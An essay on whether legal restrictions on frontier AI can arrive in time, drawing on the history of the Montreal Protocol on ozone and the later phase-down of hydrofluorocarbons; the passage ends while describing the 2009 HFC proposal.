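# Whether Restrictions on AI Can Pass in Time to Matter, Judged by Ozone and Climate Regulation

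## What "in time" means, and the stages between a warning and a working rule

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, those that can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a short instruction. Developers train such a model by using specialised chips to run an enormous number of arithmetic operations over a body of data. The chips and the operations are together called "compute". More compute has tended to yield more capable models, and officials can count operations more easily than they can measure abilities, so lawmakers often define frontier AI by the compute used in training. One bill before the US Congress sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need more than 300 years to reach that number, so developers run thousands of chips at once.

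Some people want governments to ban or restrict the building of these models. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 legislators in the United States and Britain had proposed bills against superintelligent AI, roughly AI that surpasses people in most kinds of thinking. A common objection is that such a rule, even if sensible, would come too late.

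Pessimists argue that lawmaking on this scale takes about a decade and that AI is moving too fast to allow that long. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The legal scholar Simon Chesterman is no more hopeful about international action. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) writes that action on climate change remains difficult even though the crisis is slow and the scientific consensus fairly clear, whereas AI moves fast and lacks both the consensus and the will to act.

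Others reply that governments have acted quickly when they had to, and their usual example is the ozone layer. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) recounts how industry resistance collapsed within two years of the discovery of severe ozone loss over Antarctica. *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the pessimism ahistorical and considers today's obstacles far lower than those of the Cold War. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues more modestly that people who were prepared to spend fifteen years on making a superhuman machine safe decided too quickly that the coordination needed to slow its development was hopeless.

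Much of this disagreement comes from vague terms. Two people can agree on every date and still disagree about whether governments acted quickly, because they start counting from different events, have different rules in mind, or measure against different deadlines.

### Kinds of restriction

A ban forbids an activity outright. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. It is hard to define what any ban covers. According to Chesterman, Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, thinks bans on AI techniques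 work badly because the same technique can be used for both harmless and harmful purposes. Maas would target capabilities instead, but a capability such as "able to disempower humanity" is hard to test for before someone has built the system.

A pause stops development for a period, and a cap lets it continue below a ceiling, such as a maximum amount of training compute. The same House bill contains a pause as well as a ban. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the 10²⁵ line, or deploy one not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The head of the department would adjust the 10²⁵ figure every year.

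Licensing requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Amodei proposes something close to this, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test each model above a compute threshold, and the government could block or reverse its release. In a later essay, he prefers capability thresholds to a cap on compute. Models that passed the thresholds without a matching gain in safety would be blocked, though Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no values for them. The Standard reports that current federal policy, under Executive Order 14409, rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released.

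Reporting and audit requirements make a developer disclose its safety procedures and test results, notify the authorities of serious incidents, or let auditors in, but they do not stop it from building AI systems. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois that Amodei says Anthropic supported are of this kind.

The claim that governments can regulate AI quickly may therefore be true of reporting duties and false of bans. A history of fast disclosure laws is weak evidence of how quickly governments could impose a rule that would close down a company's main line of work. Voluntary promises also need separate treatment. The accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September 2026 relies mainly on voluntary measures, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), so it does not count as a binding rule.

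### From warning to effect

The delay between a scientific warning and a real-world result consists of five intervals. The last column illustrates them with an invented history, which begins in 2000 when a chemist publishes evidence that a solvent carried on the wind poisons lakes in neighbouring countries.

| Interval | Starts with | Ends with | The solvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The first published scientific claim of serious harm | A government or intergovernmental body officially accepts that the danger needs a response | 2000–2006 |
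| Negotiation | Official recognition | Adoption: negotiators or a legislature agree the final text | 2006–2009 |
| Waiting for legal force | Adoption | Entry into force: the text becomes legally binding | 2009–2011 |
| Lead time | Entry into force | The first binding limit: someone must actually make or do less | 2011–2014 |
| Response | The first binding limit | A measurable effect, here cleaner lakes | 2014–2019 |

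How long the solvent treaty took depends on which stages are counted. A supporter can correctly say three years, from recognition to adoption, and a critic can correctly say nineteen, from the warning to the cleaner lakes. Regulatory lag, the time from a warning to the first binding rule that addresses it, was eleven years. The ozone treaty can also be made to look fast or slow, since it came two years after the Antarctic discovery and thirteen years after the first warning.

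The starting point is harder to choose for AI. Researchers warned about machines more intelligent than people decades before anyone built the models that today's bills address, so counting from the first warning makes governments look very slow. Counting from when a particular capability appeared gives a much shorter lag, and is probably fairer for a specific danger, such as a model that can carry out cyberattacks. But it understates the delay if the warnings were clear enough to act on earlier.

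Treaties pass through steps that domestic laws do not. After negotiators adopt a text, governments sign it, but a signature alone does not oblige a country to carry out the terms. A country takes on that obligation when it ratifies the treaty, formally consenting to it under its own constitution. In the United States, the president needs the support of two thirds of the Senate to ratify. The treaty enters into force once the number of countries set in its text have ratified it, and it binds only countries that ratify.

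Negotiators who cannot yet agree on limits often write a framework convention. This treaty commits its members to cooperate, share research and keep meeting, but leaves binding limits to later treaties called protocols, which countries must ratify separately. Dating the response to a danger from the framework convention makes it look prompt, even if no factory had to change anything for another ten years.

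A limit can be a phase-down, which cuts a substance in steps to a fraction of its former level, or a phase-out, which ends its production. *Lessons from Ozone* credits the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, with binding phase-out schedules, separate timetables for developed and developing countries, and trade sanctions against countries that stayed outside. The 2016 Kigali Amendment is a phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The closest AI counterpart to a phase-down would be a cap on compute that tightened every year.

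### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Two ideas from the study of technology explain why rules tend to come late. The better known is the dilemma of control, from Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980). In a technology's early years, nobody can predict its social effects. As Collingridge put it, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the effects are plain, the technology is so deeply embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and costly.

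Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control. Early on, little is known about a technology's effects because they depend on how people end up using it. Later, the technology is hard to control because companies, workers and customers have an interest in keeping things as they are. Parson thinks history plainly refutes a literal reading of the dilemma, which would make it impossible to manage any technological risk. Civil aviation became very safe even though nobody could fully analyse its risks in advance, because engineers and regulators built layers of precaution into aircraft, procedures and training. In the 1970s biologists held back early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms while they assessed the danger, then went ahead under tighter laboratory rules.

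Parson lists AI among the hard cases, technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many activities with different risks. Rules for such technologies tend to restrict the wrong activities, or researchers get around them, as they did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning. Parson was writing some years before the current generation of models. A compute threshold partly addresses his concern by giving the law something measurable to regulate, but a developer who learns to get the same capability from less compute can fall below the threshold.

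The pacing problem is that law changes more slowly than technology. It differs from Collingridge's dilemma, although *The Pacing Problem* treats the two as, in a sense, the same idea. A legislature that could pass a law overnight would still face the dilemma, because it would not know what to write. Perfect foresight would solve that, but the law would still lag behind technology if the legislature's procedures took five years.

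Amodei's account of Anthropic's own policy contains both problems. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the company expected serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take, so a detailed law risked adding paperwork while missing the real threats. It therefore backed disclosure rules, which would produce the knowledge needed for a better law later. He now considers the dangers clear and complains instead that early government action is running at least a year behind the technology. Anthropic would have been subject to any stricter law in those years, so he had an interest in judging one premature. The two problems are still worth distinguishing, because more information eases the dilemma but does little to speed up a slow legislature.

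### Three deadlines

Whether a rule arrives in time depends on the deadline, and the most obvious deadline is serious harm. The dangers Amodei has in mind are cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could hasten the other three. A late rule still prevents much of the harm if the harm builds up gradually and can heal, but it is useless after a sudden and permanent disaster. Parson observes that governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they began to clean them up. He counts this as a success, provided that nature is forgiving, with no sudden collapse and no irreversible damage.

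Major change in international institutions requires a crisis, according to Chesterman, who points out that the League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations the Second. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) similarly suggests that rapid progress on global AI rules may become politically possible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious. If so, governments will tend to act too late to prevent serious harm unless a smaller accident frightens them first. Chatham House recommends having agreements already drafted for that moment, and cites the HFC amendment, whose text was ready years before its adoption was politically possible. A ready draft shortens the negotiation but doesn't make governments willing to act any sooner.

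Entrenchment, the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, sets another deadline, but not on a single date, because each year of growth adds people with something to lose from regulation. The United States already shows signs of it. AP reports that President Trump sees the AI industry as driving the stock market and has bristled at anything that might hinder it. A government can still regulate an entrenched technology, but doing so is harder, and it may settle for a phase-down where it could once have passed a ban.

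The remaining deadline, which applies only to AI, is the point at which AI systems can speed up their own development. In the full version of this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI builds its successor without human participation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal speed limit on it. A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to build the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar responded that only a ban would be enough. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then develop the technology first.

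This deadline matters because, after it, the technology would change faster while ratification and rulemaking took as long as ever, so each year of delay would allow more change than the last. The deadline could also pass unnoticed, because using AI as a research assistant gradually becomes self-improvement, and much of the change could happen inside a company before it released anything. A law that required tests only at release might arrive in time to keep a dangerous product from the public but too late to meet this deadline. Amodei therefore wants risk assessments when a company starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally.

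Some campaigners would rather push the deadlines back than speed up legislation. A group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign in late 2026 to halt all frontier development, and its director told AP that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good legislation. A pause imposed by law must get through Congress first, so it can help only with the wait after it passes. A licensing law may be in force for years before an agency has the staff and tests to apply it, and the Sanders–Casar bill would keep development stopped during that interval. The Standard described both versions of the bill as still in committee.

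## Ozone: from the first warning in 1974 to the end of CFC production

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. The ozone layer, about 15 to 30 kilometres up in the stratosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. When more of that light reaches the ground, it causes more skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. From the 1930s manufacturers sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants, and later as spray-can propellants, solvents and gases for blowing foam. Customers liked them because they don't burn, are not very toxic and hardly react with anything.

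The warning date in this case is June 1974, when Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in the journal *Nature* that this same stability made CFCs dangerous. Rain does not wash the gases out of the air, and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so over several years they drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to split them, which frees chlorine atoms (Cl). A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃) and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO), which then loses its oxygen to a free oxygen atom:

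Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it into a less reactive compound.

CFCs last for decades, so the damage depends on how much gas has built up, and it continues long after factories stop making CFCs. In 1974, nobody had measured any ozone loss from CFCs. The warning was based on laboratory chemistry and calculation.

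### The aerosol bans

Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, give a chronology of what followed. They worked on the treaty and are proud of it, but they also record its failures. Few scientists publicly backed the warning at first. At a press conference with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, Molina and Rowland said that a 10 percent loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. They called for a ban on CFCs in hairsprays, deodorants and similar products. Manufacturers paid for full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and one trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents.

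American consumers acted before the federal government did. Oregon and the cities of Berkeley and Ann Arbor joined the campaign of boycotts and bans. SC Johnson, a maker of household sprays, broke with its industry by selling and advertising cans without CFCs, and other companies followed. Nearly every American firm had already switched by 1978, when three federal agencies banned all nonessential uses of CFCs in food, drug and cosmetic products. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also passed bans, and Norway also acted early.

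The 1978 bans came only four years after the first warning. But the American ban was narrow and did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners, foams or solvents, and most of Europe kept filling spray cans with CFCs. The ban also cost little because the replacement propellants were cheaper, which is largely why Mexico's aerosol industry switched. The 1978 bans show that governments can act quickly on a theoretical danger when a substitute is already available and the main industry survives.

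### The stalled years

After 1978, progress nearly stopped. World production of CFCs dipped and then recovered in the 1980s as other uses grew. Makers and users of cooling equipment denied the science, claimed that alternatives were unsafe or unavailable, and predicted economic ruin. European aerosol companies said they had no alternatives, but Andersen and colleagues point out that the European sprays then sold in the United States contained no CFCs.

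Genuine scientific uncertainty also contributed to the delay. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences confirmed that the ozone hypothesis was credible and estimated an eventual ozone loss of about 7 percent if emissions held steady. As chemists measured reaction rates more accurately, the estimate rose to more than 16 percent in 1979 and then fell to between 2 and 4 percent by 1984, so a government that waited for better science would have seen the danger appear to shrink.

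Representatives of 24 countries met in Stockholm in January 1982 to begin drafting a convention. The following year the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland proposed a worldwide ban on nonessential CFC sprays. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its own producers were far from using fully. Each proposal would have cost the side making it almost nothing.

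In March 1985, countries settled for a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed its members to cooperate on research, monitoring and the exchange of information. CFCs appear only in an annex, in a list of substances that might alter the ozone layer. Almost eleven years after the 1974 warning, no treaty required any country to cut CFC production.

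### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985, eight weeks after the Vienna meeting, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above Antarctica had dropped severely every southern spring since at least 1981. Several research stations, including Japanese and British ones, had already recorded a fall of about 20 percent in 1981, but none published the result at the time or checked it with the others. Japanese scientists published a first report in 1984 but did not see what it meant. Most researchers who advised governments on ozone were not following the Antarctic readings, because no model had predicted a hole there.

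According to Andersen and colleagues, Farman blamed CFCs more confidently than the evidence in the paper justified. He turned out to be right, but the proof came from aircraft measurements of the chlorine chemistry over Antarctica in August and September 1987, and the team released its findings only after countries had adopted the treaty.

Accounts differ on how much the ozone hole influenced the Montreal Protocol. The popular account is that it shocked governments into action. Richard Benedick, who led the US delegation, later said the negotiators deliberately set the hole aside because nobody could yet explain it, and worked from models of a gradual worldwide loss of ozone. These accounts could both be true if the hole influenced voters and ministers while delegates argued over the models.

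Negotiators adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 28 months after the paper reporting the ozone hole appeared on 16 May 1985. Accounts of this stage also differ on its length, with some giving nine months and others eighteen. Nine months is the length of the formal negotiation, which opened in December 1986.

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed on the first day. To enter into force, the protocol needed ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption. It took effect on 1 January 1989.

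### Why the 1987 limits were too weak

Andersen and colleagues call the protocol's original controls "meagre". Rich countries had to freeze their production and consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut them by a fifth from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. The protocol also froze halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could postpone these controls for ten years and increase their use in the meantime.

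A simple calculation shows why a cut of half would not have been enough. Let *C* be the amount of a gas in the air, *E* the amount emitted each year and *τ* the average time a molecule survives. The amount then changes each year by

*E* − *C*/*τ*.

CFC-12, then the most common refrigerant, survives in the air for about 100 years. In the mid-1980s its concentration was roughly 400 parts per trillion and rising by about 18 a year. Natural processes were removing about a hundredth of the gas, or 4 parts per trillion, each year, so emissions must have been adding about 22. Halving emissions would cut that to 11, still far more than was being removed. The concentration would keep rising, more slowly, until it levelled off near 11 × 100 = 1,100 parts per trillion, almost three times its level when the ozone hole appeared. Holding it at 400 would require cutting emissions by about 80 percent. These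 figures are rounded, and the calculation overstates the treaty's effect because it leaves out growth in developing countries and the ozone-destroying chemicals that the 1987 text did not control.

The parties replaced these limits within three years. In London in June 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000 and added carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two solvents that also carry chlorine to the stratosphere. In Copenhagen in November 1992, just over five years after requiring rich countries to halve their CFCs by 1998, they brought the end date for those countries forward to 1 January 1996. They also began to regulate methyl bromide, a pesticide, and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), related chemicals that do less damage to ozone and that companies were using as a stopgap. Developing countries had to freeze their CFC use in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it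 by 85 percent by 2007 and end it by 2010.

### How the parties could tighten the treaty

The Montreal Protocol requires a review of the evidence at least every four years. In 1988 Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme, set up expert panels on science, environmental effects, technology and economics to supply these reviews. Governments could not censor the findings. Tolba also put engineers from industry and the military on the technology panel, favouring those whose organisations had pledged to give up ozone-depleting chemicals. These engineers knew which substitutes worked, so companies could no longer simply tell ministers that none existed.

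The reviews still follow a fixed schedule, so nobody has to win a political fight to get the subject back on the agenda. The latest is the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), which the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) helps to produce. According to NOAA's timetable, outside experts review the drafts in April, a panel meets in Geneva in July to settle the executive summary, and the full assessment goes to the treaty's secretariat on 31 December.

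The protocol's provision for "adjustments" did the most to speed up regulation. Adding a new chemical to the protocol takes an amendment, which countries must ratify. Speeding up the timetable for a chemical already on the list takes only an adjustment, which binds every member six months after formal notice, without ratification. The parties adopted both an adjustment and an amendment at their London meeting. The adjustment on CFCs took effect in March 1991, about eight months later, and the amendment on new chemicals in August 1992, after more than two years. Andersen and colleagues count six adjustments and five amendments between 1990 and 2016. The yearly revision of the compute threshold in the House bill on superintelligent AI is a domestic counterpart to the adjustment.

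Trade limits gave countries a reason to join the treaty. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from countries outside it, and restrictions on exports and on products containing CFCs followed. Since nearly all the large producers had signed, a country that stayed out risked losing both its suppliers and its customers.

Poorer countries also objected that rich ones had caused the problem and would now sell them expensive substitutes. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the agreed extra cost of switching. Seven rich and seven developing countries control it jointly. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after the money was offered. The Fund still needs new money every three years. The parties were due to decide the 2027–2029 budget at their 38th meeting, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development, which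 reports on environmental talks.

### DuPont's change of position

In 1972, two years before the warning, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, invited other manufacturers to a workshop on what became of the gases after release. Nineteen companies later funded at least $20 million of research. In 1975 DuPont advertised that it would stop production if credible evidence showed a danger to health. It looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but wound the work down around 1980, when the threat of further regulation faded.

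In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group that DuPont had founded, supported international limits on the growth of CFCs. Around the same time DuPont indicated that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. But it had not accepted a phase-out. It told Congress in 1987 that no imminent crisis justified the United States acting alone, and on 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a NASA-led scientific panel reported that ozone was also thinning over populated northern latitudes, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

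*Lessons from Ozone* states that industry resistance collapsed within two years of the discovery of the ozone hole. That is accurate for limits on the growth of CFC production, which American producers accepted after 16 months. DuPont did not accept an end to production until 34 months after the discovery, six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed.

The dates suggest that regulation and substitutes advanced each other, although some people infer from DuPont's behaviour that governments could regulate only because a substitute had arrived. Chemists had known of the most likely replacements, including HFCs, for years, but in 1987 nobody was selling them in quantity for these uses. That year, a team of experts assembled by the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. No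 customer would pay that while CFCs remained legal. The prospect of regulation persuaded companies to invest, and commercial plants opened around 1990. The parties could then bring the end date forward.

DuPont's own products also mattered less than the story implies. By Andersen and colleagues' count, only about 15 percent of the applications that once used ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to HFCs by 2017. In the rest, users switched to entirely different methods, contained the chemicals better, or gave up products they did not need.

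### What happened to production and to the air

Production has almost ended. By 2017 the parties had phased out 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals the protocol controls. The atmosphere has responded much more slowly. Levels of these chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to the level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

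The size of the hole is a poor guide to progress from year to year, because it also depends on the weather. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat attributes the 2026 size mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around the pole. The hole reached 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that it could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

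According to WMO, the full assessment of 2022 projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies stay in place. Antarctic recovery would therefore come 70 years after rich countries stopped making CFCs and 56 years after developing countries did.

Estimates of how much ozone would have been lost without the treaty depend on the assumed growth in emissions. In Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), the atmospheric scientist Laura Revell says that at the emission rates of the 1970s and early 1980s, almost the entire layer would have disappeared by the middle of this century. A 1986 international assessment led by NASA projected an average loss of only about 9 percent if emissions stayed at the 1980 rate. That projection was probably too low,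 because scientists did not yet understand the Antarctic chemistry. The simulations that come near Revell's figure assume that production would have kept growing by a few percent a year.

The table below gives the five intervals for the international rules. It dates official recognition from the Stockholm meeting because the earlier national bans bound only the countries that passed them.

| Interval | From | To | Length |
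|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Molina and Rowland's paper, June 1974 | Stockholm meeting, January 1982 | 7 years 7 months |
| Negotiation | Stockholm meeting, January 1982 | Adoption of the Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 5 years 8 months |
| Waiting for legal force | Adoption, September 1987 | Entry into force, January 1989 | 1 year 3 months |
| Lead time | Entry into force, January 1989 | Freeze on CFCs, July 1989 | 6 months |
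| Response | Freeze on CFCs, July 1989 | Peak of the chemicals over Antarctica, about 2000 | About 11 years |

The first binding global limit took effect fifteen years after the 1974 warning, and governments did not begin drafting an agreement until half of that time had passed. CFC production ended in rich countries 21 and a half years after the warning and in developing ones after 35 and a half, apart from a few exempted uses such as asthma inhalers. Pessimists estimate that lawmaking on this scale takes about a decade. The negotiation took less time than that, but nearly everything else took longer.

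### Delays after the limits were law

Farmers use methyl bromide to sterilise soil before planting. The parties brought it under the protocol in 1992 and later set 2005 as the end date for rich countries. American growers, notably strawberry farmers, lobbied for exemptions, and the parties agreed to grant them where losing the chemical would cause a "significant market disruption", a phrase vague enough to cover many cases. Growers in the United States kept using methyl bromide for about another decade, although research had already indicated that the market would adjust, as it eventually did. The parties were still handling exemption requests in 2020.

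Some factories violated the ban on CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. After 2010, emissions should have come only from old foam and equipment, and should have declined. In 2018, NOAA scientists reported that emissions had instead risen by about a quarter since 2012. Researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found factories using newly made CFC-11. Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. The protocol's members took about six years to notice this large violation, even though instruments can detect CFC-11 in the air far from its source.

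A legal loophole may delay recovery longer than either. The protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, trace the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5 percent of the material would escape. About 3.6 percent actually escapes, and feedstock use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, though the parties had expected it to decline, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Emissions are therefore about nineteen times what they would be if leakage had matched the assumption and use had stayed at its 2000 level. At current rates, Reimann and colleagues expect ozone over the middle latitudes to recover 6 to 11 years late, with a best estimate of 7 years, which puts recovery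 at about 2073. That implies recovery around 2066 without the delay, much later than the 2040 given in the 2022 assessment for the world outside the poles, so the length of the delay is a better guide than the date.

### What one case can show about speed

The Montreal Protocol was late when judged by the first of the deadlines for AI, which is serious harm. The ozone hole was opening every spring before the Vienna Convention existed. The delay was bearable because chlorine slowly leaves the stratosphere and ozone re-forms, so the ozone layer could still recover under a limit imposed after the damage.

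The ozone case shows that governments can agree quickly on a binding global limit, since they did so within 28 months of the discovery of the hole. But a single case can't show how much of that speed came from the hole and how much from the earlier aerosol bans, convention and years of research. Nor can it show how fast such agreements typically come, since people cite the ozone treaty precisely because it worked. In 1970, four years before the CFC warning, the chemist Paul Crutzen warned that nitrous oxide might deplete ozone. The gas comes largely from agriculture, and 56 years later the Montreal Protocol still sets no limit on it.

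## Hydrofluorocarbons: from known greenhouse gases to a phase-down

Governments that wanted to limit HFCs had an easier task than those that negotiated the Montreal Protocol. The treaty already existed, with expert panels, a fund for poorer countries and a record of success. Fairly few chemical companies made the gases, and substitutes were on sale for many uses. Even with these advantages, none of which anyone negotiating about AI has, more than seven years passed between the first debate on an HFC limit and its adoption.

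### Why the ozone treaty spread HFCs

HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer because they contain carbon, fluorine and hydrogen but no chlorine. As the parties phased out CFCs and then HCFCs, companies turned to HFCs, mainly for refrigerators and air conditioners. In 2007 the parties agreed to phase out HCFCs sooner, which hastened the switch, and the treaty's Multilateral Fund paid for some of it. By 2016 consumption of HFCs was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, according to the draft of *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a ten-year review by the UN Environment Programme.

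HFCs trap heat, and the usual measure of how much is global warming potential (GWP). It compares the heat that one kilogram of a gas traps over a period, normally 100 years, with the heat that one kilogram of carbon dioxide traps over the same period. Let *a* be the rate at which a kilogram of the gas traps heat and *f*(*t*) the fraction still in the air after *t* years. Then

GWP = (∫₀¹⁰⁰ *a f*(*t*) d*t* for the gas) ÷ (the same integral for carbon dioxide).

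The ozone treaty uses a value of 1,430 for HFC-134a, long the standard refrigerant in car air conditioners. A car that leaks 0.7 kilograms of the gas causes about as much warming over a century as one tonne of carbon dioxide. The gas lasts about 14 years on average, so *f*(*t*) is roughly e^(−*t*/14), and three quarters of its heating happens in the first 20 years. Cutting emissions of such a gas therefore slows warming sooner than the same cut in a gas that lasts for centuries.

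Multiplying the tonnage of each gas by its global warming potential (GWP) converts it to carbon dioxide equivalent, so a treaty can set one limit for a whole family of chemicals.

### Five possible starting dates

In October 1975, sixteen months after Molina and Rowland's paper on ozone, the atmospheric scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan showed in *Science* that CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Carbon-fluorine bonds cause much of this effect. HFCs have the same bonds, so a chemist could have guessed that they would trap heat too.

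The warning date in this case is April 1990, when Donald Fisher, a DuPont scientist, and several colleagues published calculations in *Nature* of how much CFCs and their likely replacements, including HFCs, would warm the climate. The warning was weak because HFCs looked good next to CFCs. On the treaty's scale, CFC-12 has a global warming potential of 10,900, more than seven times that of HFC-134a, which replaced it. Hardly anyone was using HFCs in 1990, so any harm would depend on how much the world later used.

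Governments officially recognised the problem in December 1997, when they listed HFCs among the six gases covered by the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions. But the limit applied to the six gases combined, so a rich country could let its HFC emissions grow if it cut its emissions of another gas. Developing countries had no limit.

In April 2005 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published a special report on HFCs with the ozone treaty's technology panel (TEAP), at the request of governments in both the ozone and climate treaties. The report let governments read about ozone depletion and climate change in one place, but its emission scenarios stopped at 2015, before most of the expected growth in HFC emissions.

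In June 2009, Velders, Fahey and colleagues projected HFC emissions to 2050 in *The large contribution of projected HFC emissions to future climate forcing*. They estimated future demand from growth in population and income, taking account of the faster HCFC phase-out, measurements of the gases in the air and how users had replaced HCFCs so far. They assumed that consumption in developing countries would stop growing once it reached rich countries' 2020 levels.

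On these assumptions, annual HFC emissions would reach 5.5 to 8.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050, equal to 9 to 19 percent of the carbon dioxide emissions projected without new climate policy. Emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had peaked in 1988 at 9.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so HFCs could undo much of the Montreal Protocol's climate benefit. Velders and colleagues calculated that freezing HFC consumption and then cutting it by 4 percent a year would avoid a total of 70 to 113 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050.

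One of the five authors worked for DuPont, which was developing a replacement for HFC-134a and stood to gain from a limit. The projection also looks high today. UNEP's review projects that, without a treaty limit, emissions would rise from 1.45 billion tonnes in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050, which is below the 2009 range.

| Starting point | Date | To adoption, October 2016 | To entry into force, January 2019 |
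|---|---|---|---|
| Ramanathan's paper on CFCs and warming | October 1975 | 41 years | 43 years 3 months |
| First calculations for HFCs | April 1990 | 26 years 6 months | 28 years 9 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | 18 years 10 months | 21 years 1 month |
| IPCC/TEAP special report | April 2005 | 11 years 6 months | 13 years 9 months |
| Velders and colleagues' projection | June 2009 | 7 years 4 months | 9 years 7 months |

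The longest interval to adoption is more than five times the shortest. Counting from 1975 or 1990 judges governments harshly, because limiting HFCs in the early 1990s might have slowed the end of CFCs, which did more harm to both the ozone layer and the climate. That reason for delay mostly no longer applied by 2005, when rich countries had long since stopped making CFCs and experts from both treaties had reported on HFCs. Adoption took another eleven and a half years.

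### The negotiation

In 2009 two island states, Micronesia and Mauritius, made the first proposal to phase down HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. In their proposal, reproduced in UNEP's *Draft decisions and proposed amendments to the Montreal Protocol* (2009), they wrote that climate change threatened their existence and that HFC use was growing by about 15 percent a year under the Kyoto Protocol, although alternatives were available in many sectors. They made the proposal before the Velders paper was published, using estimates from unpublished work that its DuPont co-author, Mack McFarland, had presented in November 2008.

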